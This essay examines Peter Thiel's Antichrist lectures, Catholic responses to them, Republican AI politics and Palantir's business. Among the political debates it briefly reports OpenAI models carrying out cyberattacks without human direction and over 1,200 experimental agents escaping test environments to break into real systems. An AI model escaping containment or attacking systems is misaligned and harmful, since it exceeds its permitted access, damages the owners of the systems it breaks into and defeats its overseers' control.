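Jonathan Swift mocked such researchers a century later in *Gulliver's Travels*. The king of Laputa, a flying island, blocks the sun from towns that don't pay their taxes and threatens to drop the island on them. His astronomers live in constant fear that the sun will burn out or a comet will strike the earth. On the ground, professors try to extract sunbeams from cucumbers while people go hungry. Gulliver also meets the Struldbrugs, who cannot die but still grow old and senile. Although Thiel told Douthat that he hoped for immortal bodies, the Struldbrugs suit his complaint that existing ways of changing the body do too little.

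In Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, giving up science does not save anyone. On his last voyage, Gulliver reaches the country of the Houyhnhnms, reasonable horses who have no science. Their parliament debates only whether to exterminate the human-like Yahoos.

Thiel and Wolfe judge that Swift was right about the dangers but Bacon predicted the future better, since vaccines, railways and telephones all arrived. The machine gun and the atomic bomb arrived too, and people then began to look for ways to stop science. Thiel and Wolfe use Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87) to show what such fear makes possible. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire, pacifist and vegetarian, builds a giant fake alien and drops it on New York, killing millions. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were close to nuclear war, form a world government against the supposed invaders. When the masked vigilante Rorschach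 tries to expose the fraud, the superhuman physicist Doctor Manhattan kills him to protect the peace.

This is the only substantial appearance of AI in the two essays. Thiel and Wolfe describe Manhattan as a synthesis of "artificial general intelligence and a thermonuclear weapon", so in their reading the character who stands for AGI ends up protecting the Antichrist's world government.

*Watchmen* is also an awkward model for the dispute about AI, because Veidt invents the threat that unites the world, while Thiel has said that there is some truth in the fear of each major technology. The comic shows why people should check whether a danger is real before they give anyone power to deal with it, but it offers less guidance once they know the danger is real.

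### Oda's answer, and what happens to the Luddite

Thiel and Wolfe reply to Moore with *One Piece*, a Japanese comic by Eiichiro Oda that has sold more than 570 million copies. In the comic, a World Government has ruled the oceans for 800 years under a secret sovereign called Imu. It forbids the study of an earlier century and suppresses that century's technology. Imu backwards is *umi*, Japanese for "sea", and the ruler's full name, Nerona Imu, recalls the emperor Nero, whom some early Christians expected to return as the Antichrist. The hero, a cheerful pirate captain called Luffy, stands for Christ.

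The essay's best point is that readers who consider only the next few years will underestimate the harm of a world government that never ends. Moore's story is set minutes before a nuclear war, when a world government looks like a rescue, while Oda's is set eight centuries after one took power, when nobody remembers what danger it was meant to end. But Oda chose to make his World Government a tyranny, so his story cannot show how likely a real one would be to become tyrannical.

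Thiel and Wolfe write that the Christian, asked to choose "Antichrist or Armageddon?", answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". They do not describe this third way. Oda had not finished the series when they wrote, and they end the essay by expressing faith that he will find a third way.

These stories make Thiel's claim that today's Antichrist is a Luddite harder to defend. Bacon and Swift fit his view that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist. But Veidt grows his monster in a laboratory, and Imu has a weapon like a nuclear bomb. Both use advanced technology to rule, and Imu's government keeps such technology from everyone else.

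That makes sense, since a tyrant would want to keep useful tools. People who share Thiel's fear should therefore look most closely at anyone who would keep powerful AI while denying it to others. A world regulator could do that if it ran its own AI projects. So could a government, or a company whose researchers decided in private what outsiders may learn, as they do at Salomon's House. MIRI's proposed treaty fits this description less well, because it would keep superintelligence from everyone. But MIRI came to resemble Salomon's House in November 2018, when it announced it would keep its new research private by default.

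### Rome, March 2026

In March 2026 Thiel gave four lectures on the Bible, Christ and the end of time in a private room in Rome, a few hundred metres from the Vatican. According to Yuin Labs' *Termites*, the organisers were the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, an Italian group that wants to restore Catholicism as the basis of national identity, and the Cluny Institute, a new initiative at the Catholic University of America in Washington.

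Italian media reported that Thiel would speak at the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas (the Angelicum), where Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis. The Angelicum quickly said it was not organising the event. The National Catholic Reporter, citing the Associated Press, wrote that the Catholic universities first associated with the lectures later denied all official involvement. In *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, Chua-Eoan (2026) called it a paradox that Thiel fears a global empire but wants a technological system to restrain evil.

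Thiel says he had expected the Church to ignore him because he is a Protestant and was speaking in private. Instead, he found photographers outside the supposedly secret venue, and a priest publicly asked whether he should burn.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on AI, wrote an essay entitled "American heresy: should Peter Thiel be burned at the stake?" Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) expresses uncertainty about whether the subtitle was a joke. E-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) quotes Benanti calling Thiel's project a "theological regime change".

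The Vatican journalist Sandro Magister quotes the essay at length in Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic*. Benanti's political argument is that power used to come from owning factories and now comes from controlling how people imitate one another and connect. He says Facebook, LinkedIn and Palantir hold this power without having been elected, and he asks how democracies can absorb it. Thiel has had a similar worry. He called AI centralising in 2018 and later disliked how much it favoured large companies.

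Benanti's reading of "Voyages" is less accurate. According to Magister, he says that Thiel sees salvation only in "a despotic world government" and believes that history runs in cycles. But Thiel and Wolfe call Oda's World Government sclerotic and say it cannot last. They also open the essay by preferring the prophet Daniel, who wrote of events that happen only once, to the Greek historian Thucydides, whose lessons were meant for every age. A more defensible claim would be that Thiel's companies build tools a world government could use, whatever Thiel himself wants.

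Thiel replies to Benanti in one sentence of "The Pope and the Antichrist", noting that the priest had not attended the talk and that the alleged heresy was political, a "heresy against the liberal consensus". He answers the insult but not the question about democracy.

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who works in the Vatican's culture department, objected to Thiel's method. In an interview with Le Grand Continent, the French journal that had also published Benanti, he said that theologians handle the katechon and the Antichrist with caution, whereas Thiel uses them like two entry tickets to a start-up. He pointed out that "katechon" appears only twice in the Bible. In *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), Spadaro argues that an analysis of the lectures should begin with the slide "from capital to sacred text".

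Thiel and Wolfe do answer the demand for caution. They quote a warning by Benedict's teacher Gottlieb Söhngen that apocalyptic images overflow like a torrent and are hard to keep within bounds. They think Benedict was wrong to heed it for most of his life, because a Christian who believes that time is short ought to say so plainly. Yudkowsky could use the same argument to defend his own bluntness about AI.

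### What Leo XIV asked for

Pope Leo signed his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and it was published ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo asked governments to regulate AI, and his supporter Hale stresses his call for limits on its use in war. Magister adds that Leo discussed Silicon Valley's transhumanist hopes and whether a Christian can share them. Thiel does share them, so the two men disagree about what AI is for as well as who should control it.

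Leo XIV chose the date to match that of *Rerum Novarum*, which Pope Leo XIII issued on 15 May 1891. It asked states to protect industrial workers and defended both private property and workers' associations. Over the following decades governments limited working hours and made factories safer, mostly through national laws. Factories kept growing, and the regulation did not lead to a world government. Rules on how an army or an employer may use AI could develop in the same way. The comparison does not hold for a machine that could kill everyone, because one country's failure to regulate it would endanger all the others.

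### Benedict XVI as a witness

Thiel and Wolfe published "The Pope and the Antichrist" seven weeks after the encyclical but do not discuss it in the essay. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Fortune nevertheless read the essay as portraying the Antichrist as a technocrat. Thiel responded to Leo elsewhere, accusing him of helping China.

The essay is mostly about Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI in 2005. In 1957 he wrote a thesis on Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century Franciscan. Some followers of the abbot Joachim of Fiore had calculated that the Antichrist would come in 1260, while Thomas Aquinas taught that nobody could calculate any period for his coming. Bonaventure refused to set a date but still thought Christians should watch for the end. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Ratzinger agreed with Bonaventure and hinted at it for decades. Their strongest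 evidence is a private letter from 2015 in which the retired pope wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". The letter became public only after his death, and Inside the Vatican (2023) considered it "quite authentic".

Thiel and Wolfe then ask whom Benedict suspected. "Everybody who thinks about the Antichrist for long enough identifies a specific candidate", they write. They set aside his successor, Francis, and settle on Hans Küng, a liberal Swiss theologian who taught at the University of Tübingen. They connect Küng to Solovyov's *A Short Tale of the Antichrist*, which Thiel had recommended to Robinson. Its villain holds an honorary doctorate from Tübingen and wins the world over with a best-selling book, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which has something in it for everyone. He says that Christ brought a sword and that he will bring peace. Küng campaigned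 for a "world ethic" that all religions could share, and argued that nations would have no peace until religions did. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Benedict's, attacked Küng's project in terms that Thiel and Wolfe find strikingly close to Solovyov's.

Benedict mentioned the Tübingen doctorate at least twice, but he may simply have enjoyed a joke about a university where he had once taught. In September 2005, a few months after his election, he received Küng for a long and friendly conversation. The Vatican's statement afterwards praised Küng's work to promote shared moral values, and Benedict would hardly have approved it if he thought Küng was the Antichrist.

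Benedict is also a poor ally against world government. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), he called for "a true world political authority", bound by law, that would work on disarmament and environmental protection, among other tasks, and leave decisions to smaller bodies wherever they could manage them. He evidently thought such an authority could exist without the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe do not mention this proposal.

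Even the remark they quote from a 2018 interview, that modern society is formulating an "anti-Christian creed", fits their argument poorly. His examples of what people could no longer safely oppose were same-sex marriage, abortion and the making of human beings in a laboratory. In the last example, a technology goes ahead despite a Christian's objections, which is roughly the opposite of what Thiel fears.

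Reviewers disagreed about the essay. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Benedict believed he was living in the end times. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says Thiel misunderstands Benedict, and warns that a pope who served an American president would harm both the country and the Church. Benedict could have believed the end was near and still wanted a treaty in the meantime, so his belief doesn't necessarily support Thiel.

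Thiel relies on both Solovyov and Girard, who differ on how to respond to evil. Christianity Today's *A Short Story of Antichrist* (1965) explains that Solovyov opposed the novelist Leo Tolstoy's doctrine of not resisting evil and wanted Christians to fight it relentlessly. Girard's final advice was much nearer to Tolstoy's, so Thiel has to choose between Solovyov and Girard whenever he decides how to treat an opponent.

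### "Neither" or "both"

In *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*, a Catholic commentary from shortly before the Rome lectures, Mulgrave (2026) sums up Thiel's view as the belief that technological advance is the enemy of tyranny. Farrow reads Thiel the same way. He says Thiel sees the entrepreneur as the katechon because entrepreneurs keep technology moving too fast for any single power to capture.

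Speed can protect people in this way if new tools spread widely, as printing presses and personal computers did. It protects them less well when each advance costs billions, because only a few companies and states can keep up. Farrow also asks whether the West is already becoming more like China, helped by its richest entrepreneurs, who are fond of biometrics and surveillance.

Farrow's deeper objection is theological. He says that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is not a biblical choice and that the answer can only be "both", because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there. Thiel came close to agreeing in Paris, when he predicted that a world state would end in an explosion of violence. But he cannot accept Farrow's conclusion that technology can neither bring the Antichrist nor restrain him, because Christ and the Antichrist come when God allows it. If Farrow is right,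 no law about AI will change the date, and Thiel's case against regulation would have to rest on his secular arguments about power.

Farrow's sharpest question is why Thiel and Wolfe "show no interest in Jesus Christ". They do find Christ in Luffy, and they end by urging Christians to pray, but they hope mainly for new technology. Farrow writes that "deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian". Thiel has advised people to go to church since 2023, when Palaver corrected him in Paris. Thiel had told the audience that he, like Girard, did not offer practical guidance. Palaver stood up and replied that young people had often asked Girard what to do, and that he had told them to go to church.

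Churchgoers can still disagree about who should decide what AI companies may build. Farrow agrees with Thiel that invention is a proper human activity and that fear of it is no solution. He recommends prudence, then asks, "But whose prudence?" Thiel would leave most of the judgment to competing inventors, while Leo wants governments to share in it. Farrow doubts that the inventors can judge well, since they do not trust one another's prudence.

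## The 2026 Nashville lectures and Thiel's place in Republican politics

By autumn 2026, some of the people building the most powerful AI systems were themselves asking for a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), Amodei feared that AI able to improve itself could advance too fast for the companies to control. He pointed to recent cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out together without human direction. Altman and Musk backed his call the same day.

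Sixteen days later, Thiel began a new series of Antichrist lectures in Nashville. He had long described the people who want to slow AI as activists and philanthropists who had gained influence over the industry. By then, the heads of three leading AI companies agreed with part of what those people were asking for.

### Four Mondays in Nashville

The Pamphleteer, a local news outlet, organised the series with Meriwether Academy. Its event notice, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, offered four Monday evenings for $100, each with an hour's lecture and an hour's discussion, all off the record. In a hostile account for Baptist News Global, Jill Smiley (2026) says that guards made people hand over notebooks, pens and even Bibles on the first night. Even so, Motycka reports in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the Nashville Scene had several complete transcripts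 and recordings less than an hour after the first lecture ended. Politico also obtained recordings, and Fortune's account of the lectures of 28 September and 5 October relies on them.

In the third lecture, on 12 October, Thiel returned to themes from his earlier talks. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) reports that he again traced the retreat from science to the atomic bomb, and also blamed a class of managers that had emerged to manage the public's fear. Thiel said that people like Yudkowsky had crippled progress in AI and in new financial instruments. Yudkowsky is not known for campaigning about finance, so either Thiel or his summariser combined two separate complaints. Thiel also held out a fistful of cash, as he had in San Francisco, and argued that the Antichrist would want to control every payment.

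The writer for VisuNews thought Thiel was hedging about who the Antichrist might be. The Nashville Scene's reporter reached a similar conclusion in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* and put the length of the series at about six hours. In the last lecture, on 19 October, Thiel expressed less trust in the Catholic Church than before. He called it a dubious ally and Nashville "arguably the global capital of Protestantism", according to Hale (2026) in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*. In July he had written in *First Things* that, although a Protestant, he hoped to be "more Catholic than the average Catholic".

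### An unpopular technology

In the first two lectures, Thiel gave his explanation for why so many public figures were talking about AI. Tuddenham quotes him as saying that many people "know that AI is politically unpopular" and want to use that to become popular. He put Barack Obama and Pope Leo in this group. "Obama knows the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI," he said. He claimed that Leo needed something popular to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals.

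Obama had asked for something milder than opposition. At a fundraiser in September, he told Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the party should build a framework for a public conversation about AI policy if it won back the House. He also wanted Democrats hoping to run for president in 2028 to make AI one of their central issues. He may have been acting out of both ambition and concern, and outsiders can't know how much each mattered.

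The accusation against Leo does not fit the dates well. He named AI as one of his main concerns on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he explained his choice of name. He would have had to plan the distraction before he had settled into the job. Even if Thiel were right about both men's motives, that would not make AI any less dangerous.

Thiel had not relied on this argument in San Francisco, where he spoke of a tyrant who takes advantage of people's sincere fear of a catastrophe. In Nashville he described politicians who read the polls. He had partly predicted this situation in 2024, when he told Rogan that the public would turn against AI if the industry could not explain what ordinary people would gain from it.

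The new argument is hard to reconcile with his warning that regulation leads towards a "one world government". If politicians gain votes by promising to regulate AI, the demand comes from voters, who can change their minds and elect someone else, whereas nobody could remove the ruler he warns about. Thiel could answer that he has always expected the Antichrist to be popular, and that voters may hand over powers they can't get back. But he would then need to show which of the proposed rules would be irreversible, and a party's plan for a conversation about policy is unlikely to be one of them.

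### The memo and the accord

Trump's allies were meanwhile running their own campaign. On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, described a memo circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there had written that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp referred to the movement's interest in animal welfare.

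The memo also placed Amodei among the people who built effective altruism's network. He says he is not a member of the movement, and histories of it usually start with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The memo had better evidence for his company's personal ties to the movement, since Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky.

Within two weeks Thiel was telling his Nashville audience that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many AI workers. His criticism plainly resembled the memo's, but the timing does not show that he had anything to do with it. By then the movement had critics in both parties. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". The memo's complaints were about veganism, abortion and rights for machine minds, whereas Thiel objects mainly to a world state. Administration officials had also given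 a reason unlike Thiel's when they advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, saying that Amodei was "a little too weird".

Trump did not treat AI safety itself as a fringe cause. On 29 September, the day after Thiel's first lecture, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

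The accord is weak by the standards of MIRI, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise may face nothing worse than embarrassment. But it does separate audits of AI companies from international control of AI, which Thiel tends to link. The same administration has rejected international control and asked American companies to let auditors in, and it evidently saw no contradiction.

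### Money and former colleagues

Thiel backed Trump when few other technology investors would. He spoke at the Republican convention in July 2016, gave $1.25 million to help elect Trump that autumn, and joined the presidential transition team.

His largest known political gifts came later and went to two of his former employees. JD Vance had worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded. As the National Catholic Reporter notes, Thiel gave $15 million to a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums) supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio. He spent about as much on Blake Masters, who had headed the Thiel Foundation and was running for the Senate in Arizona. Thiel had also introduced Vance to Trump in 2021 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to *MAGA Billionaire Caught Turning on Trump in Leaked Audio* (McHardy, 2026).

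Letters from Leo's *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* says that Vance would not have won without Thiel's money. That is possible but hard to establish. Ohio was leaning Republican, so the difficult contest was the primary, which Vance won with about 32 per cent of the vote less than three weeks after Trump endorsed him. Masters, who also had Thiel's millions and Trump's endorsement, won his primary but lost the general election. Thiel's money kept Vance in the race long enough to be worth endorsing, but the introduction at Mar-a-Lago may have helped him more.

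Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that he would not give to any candidate in the 2024 election and that he had refused Trump's request for $10 million. The largest donor of that campaign was Musk, Thiel's former PayPal colleague, who spent more than $250 million to elect Trump and other Republicans. People close to Thiel helped bring in this administration, but Musk disagrees with him about the pace of AI and now supports the slowdown that Amodei proposed.

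Other Thiel associates took jobs in the Trump administration. David Sacks had been PayPal's chief operating officer and had written a book with Thiel in 1995 attacking multiculturalism at Stanford. The New York Times reported that at a fundraising dinner at his house in June 2024, Sacks and others there urged Trump to choose Vance as his running mate. Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency that December. Michael Kratsios, once Thiel's chief of staff, became the president's science adviser. Both helped lead the writing of the administration's July 2025 AI plan, and Sacks pushed for the December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

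### Where Thiel, Vance and Sacks differ

All three men have opposed slowing AI for safety's sake. Their reasons overlap only in part, as their statements from 2024 to 2026 show.

| | Thiel | Vance | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How real is the danger? | Some truth in the fears, but a godlike AI is "nonsense" | Worried, after reading a forecast of runaway AI | The "doomer narratives" were wrong |
| Why not slow down? | It leads towards a world state and helps China | China might not pause, and big companies may want rules that shut out rivals | Companies use fear to get rules that hurt smaller rivals |
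| What should people fear from AI? | Surveillance and central control | Chatbots that damage young people's relationships | Systems that distort the truth to suit those in power |

Vance gave his best-known speech on the subject at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean dropping every concern.

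Three months later, Vance sounded less certain. Ross Douthat asked him on the New York Times podcast, a month before Thiel appeared on it, whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and end up in command. Thiel made a similar argument about China against the pope in 2026. But Vance also told Douthat that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he thought the Church was. Thiel has called the pope a useful idiot for trying to provide that leadership.

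Sacks makes a commercial argument. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it, for example by asking for safety paperwork that start-ups cannot afford. One test of the accusation is what the rules cost and whom they cover. California's 2025 law reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, so it mostly spares the small firms that Sacks says he wants to protect.

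Sacks also gave a factual reason to doubt the danger. In August 2025 he pointed out that the leading models were similar in ability, whereas the pessimists had expected one of them to improve itself and leave the rest behind. That was a fair observation about 2025, but it is a weaker argument now that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and several closely matched systems could still be dangerous. Of the three, Sacks comes closest to disputing the advocates' forecasts, while Thiel argues mostly about what people will do with their fear.

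### What influence can anyone document?

Thiel's ties to Republican officials are documented, but an official who shares his opinion may hold it for other reasons. Good evidence that Thiel changed a policy would be an official who credits him, a draft he wrote, or at least a decision that follows his advice and departs from the official's earlier view.

Two cases come close. In 2019, Trump praised Thiel and promised within days to look into his accusations against Google, which showed that Thiel could get the president's attention, but nothing came of the accusations. On 24 September 2025, nine days after Thiel's first San Francisco lecture, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". That statement closely matches Thiel's views, but Republicans had distrusted international bodies for decades before he lectured on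 them, and almost any adviser Trump might have chosen could have given the same speech.

Thiel's most lasting influence is probably through people he employed early in their careers, such as Vance and Kratsios, who now help run the country. He had little success when he tried to staff the government directly. Max Chafkin's biography *The Contrarian* reports that he proposed about 150 names for Trump's first administration, and that Trump's team took few of them.

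Thiel's influence on Vance looks personal and religious. In his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, Vance calls Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met" and says that Thiel played a large part in his journey to the Catholic Church. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's sway over Catholics such as Vance should worry people more than his ideas do. Letters from Leo, Hale's newsletter, says that Thiel has urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions. If so, Vance's remarks to Douthat suggest that he does not simply take the advice.

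There is also evidence that Thiel's influence is limited. On 12 October he told his Nashville audience that he was sceptical of Trump's war with Iran and that "we should not have done it", according to McHardy. He said that he still supported the president. His remarks do not prove that Trump ignored him, because he may never have lobbied against the war. The accord is a better test because it concerns Thiel's own subject. Trump signed safety commitments while Thiel was lecturing against the people who ask for them, which is hard to explain if Thiel had real control over the administration's AI policy.

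Catholic voters swung by 21 points in the midterm elections, 15 days after the last lecture. Hale's headline suggests that they too delivered a verdict, but the swing is weak evidence of their views on AI because petrol cost $4.27 a gallon in October, the war was unpopular, and Trump's approval had fallen to the low 30s.

### The same charge in the *Stanford Review*

On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published what it called an investigation of the slowdown campaign. Thiel co-founded the paper in 1987, and *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen* (Grimberg, 2026) says he wanted "to argue against everyone else on campus". His role in founding the paper is not evidence that he directed the article. The article does show that the charge he had put to Altman in 2023 was by then in wider use.

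In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into real computer systems. Two days later, a Democratic congressman introduced a bill requiring an "AI kill switch", and a Republican introduced a revised bill on frontier AI. Anthropic was among the top sources of campaign money for both sponsors. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

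Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang links them to effective altruism through their leaders' careers and their donors. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, donated to a political committee that got most of its money from a group financed mainly by Anthropic.

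Some of these links are solid, and readers of the letter had good reason to want to know about them, but others are weak. Wang counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, though that institute promotes technological progress, a cause much closer to Thiel's. "Premeditated" also fits badly with the order of events. The organisers could not have planned the escape of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI itself disclosed. They had a week to react to it, and activists of every kind try to be ready to respond to such events.

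Above all, the article infers control from shared employers, donors and friends. Thiel's critics often reason about him in the same way. The accord suggests that Thiel isn't in charge of American AI policy, even though he employed the vice president and the president's science adviser and wrote a book with the president's AI adviser. Similarly, many of the 1,300 employees may have signed because they had watched the agents escape, rather than because of such ties.

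## Palantir, Thiel's AI investments and the charge of self-interest

Thiel's critics make two complaints about his business and often treat them as one. The first is that he fears a global surveillance state but has helped build the tools it would need. The second is that the Antichrist he describes looks a lot like the people who would regulate his companies. Either could be true without the other, since Thiel could sincerely hold views that his business contradicts, or hold consistent views that serve his interests.

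### What Palantir sells

Palantir's software joins up records that an organisation already holds. A police force may keep arrests in one database, car registrations in another and phone records in a third. The software organises them all by the people, vehicles and addresses they describe, and links these to one another. An analyst can then start from a number plate and find the car's owner, the people who share her address and the phone numbers they called. Since 2023 the company has also sold a platform that applies AI models to the joined-up data, for example to summarise reports. Most of these models come from other companies.

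The CIA's venture fund was an early investor in Palantir, and The Irish Times (2025) counts the agency among the company's most lucrative clients. The Nation (2026) says Palantir's software runs case management for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, and combines data for the Pentagon and the intelligence services. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

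Thiel has more power over Palantir than most chairmen have over their companies. He and two other founders, Stephen Cohen and the chief executive, Alex Karp, hold special shares that can give them just under half of all votes, even if they sell much of their other stock.

Governments provide about half of Palantir's revenue. Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* that total revenue nearly doubled in a year to $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026. 金融界's Chinese summary of the company's earnings call, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate the government figures by subtraction.

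| Third quarter of 2026, $ million | United States | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 984 | 184 | 1,168 |
| Governments | 953 | 192 | 1,145 |
| Total | 1,937 | 376 | 2,313 |

The American government alone provided 41 per cent of Palantir's revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that this income was 90 per cent higher in the previous quarter than a year earlier. Karp has attributed the company's growth partly to its alliance with the government (Fortune, 2025).

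### Would the Antichrist buy it?

Ross Douthat raised the first complaint with Thiel in their June 2025 interview. In the passage that The Nerd Reich quotes, he pointed out that Thiel was deeply invested in surveillance and warfare technologies. He said that an Antichrist who imposed order on a frightened world "would maybe be using the tools that you are building", and suggested that such a ruler might stop all further progress but keep Palantir.

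Thiel replied that there were many scenarios and said, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he didn't think so either, and asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel then talked about American drug and nuclear regulators, whose decisions he thinks other countries follow. He explained why people might submit to a world ruler, but not what would stop that ruler from using software made by Thiel's company.

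At Aspen a year later, Thiel gave a more personal answer. Kew (2026), in *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig*, reports that he rejected the idea that Palantir belongs to a "deep state", called its leaders "loyal-dissident-type people" and said that neither he nor Karp holds a security clearance. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't answer Douthat's question about the people who might use the software, because it describes only the people who sell it.

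Palantir's better defence is the design of its products. Thiel told Forbes in 2013 that he had founded the company to reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties. The software can limit which records each analyst may open, and it can log every search so that a supervisor can catch someone who looks up a former girlfriend. Paper files offer neither protection. But the customer sets the permissions and reads the logs, so the same features would help a dictator monitor his own police.

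The other defence is that a strong America holds back something worse. Palantir refuses to work with the Chinese Communist Party, and Thiel thinks China will set the terms if the West loses its technical lead. On this view the United States is the katechon, and Palantir supplies it with software. Thiel himself pointed out the weakness in this defence when he told his San Francisco audience that America was the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. If he is right, Palantir's largest customer, which already has the company's software, is also the government most likely to become what he fears.

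J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the source of Palantir's name, contains a similar warning. Wise people made the palantíri, or seeing stones, for good purposes, but Sauron captures one and uses it to deceive the rulers who look into the others.

Thiel once viewed worldwide surveillance much more favorably. In 2004, a year after he founded Palantir, he presented a paper on Carl Schmitt, published as "The Straussian Moment". In it he dismissed the United Nations as a place of endless debate and suggested considering instead Echelon, the secret cooperation of intelligence services, as "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". On the podcast Straight White American Jesus, Bradley Onishi calls Palantir the application of what Thiel learned from the political philosopher Leo Strauss. Onishi takes the lesson to be that a country at war must use illiberal methods outside the normal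 channels.

IWM's *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness* places Palantir in the same history. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon project to search Americans' records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off its funding in 2003, the year Thiel founded Palantir.

Thiel's fears changed over time, which may partly answer the charge of inconsistency. He told Tyler Cowen that just after the attacks of 2001 he feared disorder more than a world state. Palantir dates from that period, and the Antichrist lectures express his later fear of a world state. People may change their minds, and a founder cannot easily take back what he has sold. But Thiel still chairs the company, so one would expect him to want strict limits on how customers may use its products. In 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build a system that draws on other agencies' records to track people it wanted to deport. Thiel sees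 the mark of the beast in bank reporting rules, and he has at least as much reason to worry about this system.

### Karp's case

Alex Karp argues for AI weapons without mentioning an Antichrist. In a *New York Times* essay in July 2023, he compared the current moment in AI to the building of the atomic bomb. He admitted that even the makers of large language models don't fully know why the models work, and he asked for technical and legal barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids and military networks. He still rejected a halt, arguing that America's enemies would carry on. A month earlier, he had told the BBC that many people wanted a pause because they had no product.

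In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, Karp presents this as a duty. Naked Capitalism (2026) reproduces the start of Palantir's summary of the book, which says that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Karp also makes a commercial version of the argument, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026), that institutions are dividing into those that adopt AI and those that fall behind.

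Karp and Thiel agree that China makes a pause unwise, but Karp wants engineers and the government to work together far more closely, while Thiel's lectures are about what happens when a government knows and controls too much. Karp also worries less about the weapons themselves. Thiel told Joe Rogan that he saw no "good endgame" to the competition that pushes armies towards autonomous drones, although Palantir earns money from that competition. In 2023 Karp asked for some of the precautions that AI safety advocates want, and it is hard to find a similar request in anything Thiel has said since.

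### Claude at the Pentagon

Palantir also does business with Anthropic, the AI company that Thiel's allies attack most. In November 2024 the two companies and Amazon announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's platform, including to work with secret documents. Palantir provided the organised data and access controls, and Claude read and summarised the material.

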